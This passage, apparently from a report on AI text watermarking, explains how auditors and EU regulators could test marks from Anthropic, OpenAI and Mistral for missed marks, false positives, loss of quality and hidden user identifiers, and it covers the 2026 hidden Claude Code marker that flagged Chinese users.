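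Testing every combination of model, language and setting would take a lot of work. Anthropic lists 19 models with text marks. Testing each in ten languages at three settings makes 570 combinations, and collecting 20 replies for each would mean 11,400 replies. The auditor would also have to repeat some of the tests through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A sensible audit would test a sample of these combinations, concentrating on the ones most likely to fail.

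Even a service that gets a perfect result could be searching the developer's logs for the text instead of testing for a pattern in the words. An auditor with the key and the code could rule this out by calculating the scores on their own computer.

### Measuring the false positive rate on old text

To measure false positives, an auditor needs text that certainly has no mark. The safest choice is text written before the model existed, such as student essays from 2015. Unpublished essays are better than famous books, because a dishonest service could recognise the books and always report no mark.

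Suppose the auditor submits 3,000 old texts and the detector doesn't flag any of them. If the true false positive rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If a detector produces no false positives on 3,000 unmarked texts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no false positives, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of texts. One false positive would raise it to about 0.16%. To support a claim of one false positive in a million, the auditor would need about three million texts without a false positive.

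If a detector has a stated false-alarm rate of 1%, as OpenAI's does, the auditor should expect about 30 false alarms in 3,000 texts. A count between about 19 and 41 would be consistent with the claim. Sixty would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Zero would suggest that the detector is stricter than OpenAI says and therefore probably misses more marked text.

These limits apply only to the kinds of text in the sample. If just 60 of the 3,000 essays were by non-native writers and the detector flagged none of them, the false positive rate for that group could still be as high as 4.9%. The auditor would need about 3,000 essays by non-native writers to lower that limit to 0.1%, and about the same number for each language or subject that mattered.

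In theory, the groups should have similar rates, because the key is unrelated to how anyone writes. But a detector that doesn't handle repeated phrases properly could have a higher rate for legal contracts, code or writing by learners who rely on a few set expressions. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore defines reliability partly as how consistently a technique performs across purposes and subject areas.

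An auditor with the code could learn more from the same texts by testing each of the 3,000 essays with 1,000 made-up keys in place of the secret one. These three million tests would not be fully independent, but they would show whether the formula gave correct p-values on real writing. The auditor would still need the real key to check whether it happened, by chance, to favour several very common phrases.

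### Testing whether the writing is as good

Anthropic's help page states that the mark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of Claude's replies. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) notes that this wording, taken literally, rules out even slight changes. An experiment could not confirm such an absolute claim, but it could show that any loss was small.

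The obvious experiment is to send the same prompts with the mark on and off, and ask readers which replies they prefer without telling them which are marked. If readers preferred the unmarked replies 52% of the time, an auditor would need about 5,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Meta's test of its first TextSeal mark used 6,000 comparisons, enough to detect a difference of that size overall but not in each of the five languages tested.

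Outsiders can run this experiment on models from OpenAI and Mistral, whose business customers can switch the mark on and off. They can't do it with new Claude models, which have never been available without the mark. Anyone who saved replies from an older Claude model before Anthropic began marking its text could compare them with newer replies, but Anthropic might have changed other things in the meantime.

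An auditor can use the same switch to measure how much variety the mark removes, by asking one question 100 times with the mark on and 100 times with it off. With access to the code, the auditor could also average each token's probability over many keys and check that the result matches the token's probability without the mark.

### Whether a mark can identify the user

A mark can carry a message as well as a yes-or-no signal. *SimpleMark* gives user identifiers and timestamps as examples. Thirty bits are enough to give each of a billion users a different number.

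*Watermarking AI-Generated Text and Code*, a web page by George Mason University's InvisibleID project, shows messages of various lengths hidden in 200 tokens from a small Llama model. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so higher perplexity usually means less natural writing.

| Bits hidden | Bits recovered correctly | Perplexity of unmarked text | Perplexity of marked text |
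|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23 | 5.08 | 5.88 |
| 36 | 36 | 5.56 | 7.61 |
| 155 | 140 | 3.76 | 7.93 |
| 180 | 166 | 5.03 | 7.75 |

These are single examples chosen for display, so they don't show how often the methods succeed, but a 150-word text clearly has enough room for a user number. A real system would also need spare bits, since one wrong bit could point to the wrong person.

A developer could also trace users without a message, by giving each user a different key. To find out who generated a text, it would test the text against every user's key. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, worked out how much text this takes when the mark is distortion-free. With N users, an entropy of h bits per token and a probability of at most δ of naming an innocent user, the developer needs about

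log₂(N/δ) / h tokens

With a billion users and δ at 1%, the top line is about 37 bits. In the best case, where the mark uses all the entropy and nobody has edited the text, 37 tokens would be enough at one bit of entropy per token. A mark that used only 0.12 bits per token, as in the "warm" and "cold" example, would need about 300 tokens.

Tracing a text to a user takes more text than detecting that a machine wrote it, because the developer has to rule out all the other users. Li and colleagues prove that some texts are long enough for detection but too short for tracing. They have not solved the case of edited text, so their result doesn't show how well tracing would work on a revised essay.

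According to Rijo, OpenAI states that its detector reports only whether it finds a mark and does not identify the user. The mark itself could contain more than the detector reports. Anthropic's help page does not mention Claude's mark containing any information about the user. Claude's mark is based on SynthID-Text, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the published version carries no message. But some marks do carry messages, so leaving one out is a design choice that a developer could change.

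No evidence has emerged that either company's text mark identifies users, but an outsider couldn't tell if it did. An auditor could generate text from many accounts and check whether the service detected the mark in all of it, but a yes-or-no answer would be the same whether or not the mark contained a user number.

An auditor can sometimes detect secret per-account keys by comparing replies from different accounts. Suppose a company used Aaronson's method with 64 keys and said it picked one at random for each request. An auditor could send the same prompt repeatedly from one account, and then from several. If the company had instead assigned each account its own key, every reply within an account would be identical. If it picked keys at random, only about 1.6% of pairs of replies would match. A company that mixed in other random numbers would be much harder to catch.

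Even with the key and the code, an auditor might not be able to rule out a second, hidden mark. Marks such as textGrain and TextSeal2 use ordinary random numbers alongside the keyed ones to keep replies varied. A dishonest developer could produce those supposedly ordinary numbers with a second key that depended on the user. An auditor who had only the first key would find the expected mark and see nothing unusual.

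### The Claude Code case

A hidden marker about users turned up in an Anthropic product in 2026, in requests to Claude rather than in Claude's replies. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer, checked whether the computer was set to one of two Chinese time zones and whether the user was connecting through an address linked to China or to a Chinese AI lab.

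The program recorded the result by altering the line "Today's date is", which it sent to Anthropic with the user's request. It changed the format of the date and replaced the apostrophe with one that looked almost the same. People would be unlikely to notice these changes, but software on Anthropic's servers could read them.

The check had been in the program since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, but the release notes did not mention it. The Decoder credits a Reddit user with exposing it and reports the user's claim that Anthropic had scrambled its code so that a simple text search would not find it. Malwarebytes, a security company, credits an independent developer known as Thereallo, who found the marker by reverse-engineering the program.

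Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the marker was "an experiment" that Anthropic had launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to prevent distillation, which means training another company's model on Claude's answers. Shihipar said Anthropic had since developed stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker, and would do so in the next day's release. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) also reported the removal, on 1 July.

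The case is a good reason not to rely only on a company's public description of its product, because Anthropic's description left out a marker that gave Anthropic information about the user. It is not evidence that Claude's text mark tracks anyone, since the two systems work differently and Anthropic said its aim was to prevent abuse of its service.

Software is much easier to inspect when it runs on a user's own computer. People could open Claude Code and find the instruction that changed the apostrophe. Outsiders can't examine the software that marks Claude's replies because it runs on servers, and the pattern it leaves is in ordinary words instead of an odd character.

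### Open code and a committed key

Open-source code, such as Google's, lets outsiders look for mistakes and for places that could hold a message. According to 樊, OpenAI researcher Weijie Su said publishing textGrain's code would let the research community improve it. Even a published description can help. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found textGrain's theoretical weakness by studying OpenAI's technical report. But outsiders can't tell from published code what a company's servers are running.

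A company could also publish a commitment to its key, which would fix the key without revealing it:

1. The developer combines the key with a long random string and computes a hash of the two.
2. It publishes the hash on a known date.
3. Later, it shows the key and the string to an auditor in private.
4. The auditor computes the hash again. If it matches, the developer has not changed the key since that date.

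Committing to a key before the text appeared would prevent a developer from choosing one to suit the case. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to claim its model had written a particular text could try many keys, and about one in 1,000 would give a p-value of 0.1% or less by chance. The commitment would not show that the developer used the key for every reply or that it had no second key.

### Inspectors and official tests

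An independent key holder could repeat a disputed test without the developer, but would know only about the keys it had received.

An inspector could look for a second key by asking the developer to replay some requests. The developer would provide the model's probabilities and all the random numbers, and the inspector would recompute each token. If the inspector also supplied the starting value for the ordinary random numbers, a second key couldn't influence those replies. The developer might still treat other requests differently, so the inspector would have to choose the requests without warning.

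Regulators could run their own test sets. One set would contain old text in many languages, to measure false positives. The other would contain prompts, which officials would send through ordinary accounts to check the responses for missing marks. The regulator would have to keep both sets secret and replace them regularly, or developers could tune their systems to pass. This is probably the most practical way to check the first two claims, since it needs only a detection service and would let the public compare companies on the same texts. It would not show whether a mark could identify users.

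### What Mistral's proofs establish

Mistral reports that its method's guarantees are machine-checked in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The two main guarantees are that the mark is distortion-free and that the detector's p-values are conservative.

A machine-checked proof is very strong evidence that the mathematics is correct. An auditor only has to check that the theorem matches Mistral's claim and that its assumptions are reasonable, rather than search the argument for gaps. One necessary assumption is that the keyed function's numbers behave like random ones.

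The proof covers only the method, so it can't show that Mistral's engineers programmed the method correctly, that the servers run that program, or that the mark is switched on. A proof that a method carries no message would have the same limit, because the company could be running a different method. Auditors should therefore use proofs to decide what to test, and then test the service.

### The alternative of a published counting rule

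A published counting rule would avoid many of these problems. If a company announced that every sentence its model wrote had an even number of words, a newspaper could collect 1,000 replies and count the words in each sentence, without needing a key or the company's permission. It could run the same count on old novels to measure the false positive rate.

Anyone could also imitate the rule, but this matters less in an audit than in a dispute over authorship, because an auditor who gets replies directly from the chatbot knows where they came from. A teacher with an unfamiliar essay doesn't know its source, and if it has only even sentences, a student might have written it that way as a joke.

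An auditor who checked the text against the published rule still couldn't tell whether it carried information about the user. The rule fixes only the number of words in each sentence, so the developer could use a secret key to influence which words the model chose, and the auditor could miss this private mark.

### Who enforces Article 50(2)

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act leaves enforcement mainly to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products follow EU rules. The European Commission's AI Office has the same powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fines are large enough to influence how companies design their marks. Chamberlain, a law firm, argues that the fines make Anthropic's choice to mark text worldwide more defensible than marking it only in the EU.

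The authorities' powers come largely from the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020. They can demand documents, technical specifications and data, as well as access to a product's software when they need it to assess compliance. They can also inspect a company's premises without notice, buy products under a false identity and take them apart for evidence. An authority could therefore open ordinary accounts, test the replies and compare the results with the developer's internal tests.

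It is less clear whether an authority could demand the secret key. The AI Act's specific rule on access to source code covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and applies only when other checks are not enough. For an ordinary chatbot, the authority would have to rely on its general powers. A developer could reply that handing over the key would risk forgery and that a detection service was enough. That reply would be reasonable if the authority were checking for missing marks or false positives, but not if it were checking for hidden messages.

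Article 50(2) doesn't prohibit a mark that identifies the user, but EU data protection law would apply, because a number that a company can link to a person is personal data. The company would need a legal basis for using the number and would have to tell users about it. Data protection authorities can demand access to personal data and to the equipment that processes it, so they may be better placed than market surveillance authorities to investigate a hidden user number.

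Outsiders don't have these powers, but under the AI Act anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. A researcher who found unmarked replies could send the authority the prompts, settings and dates so officials could repeat the test.
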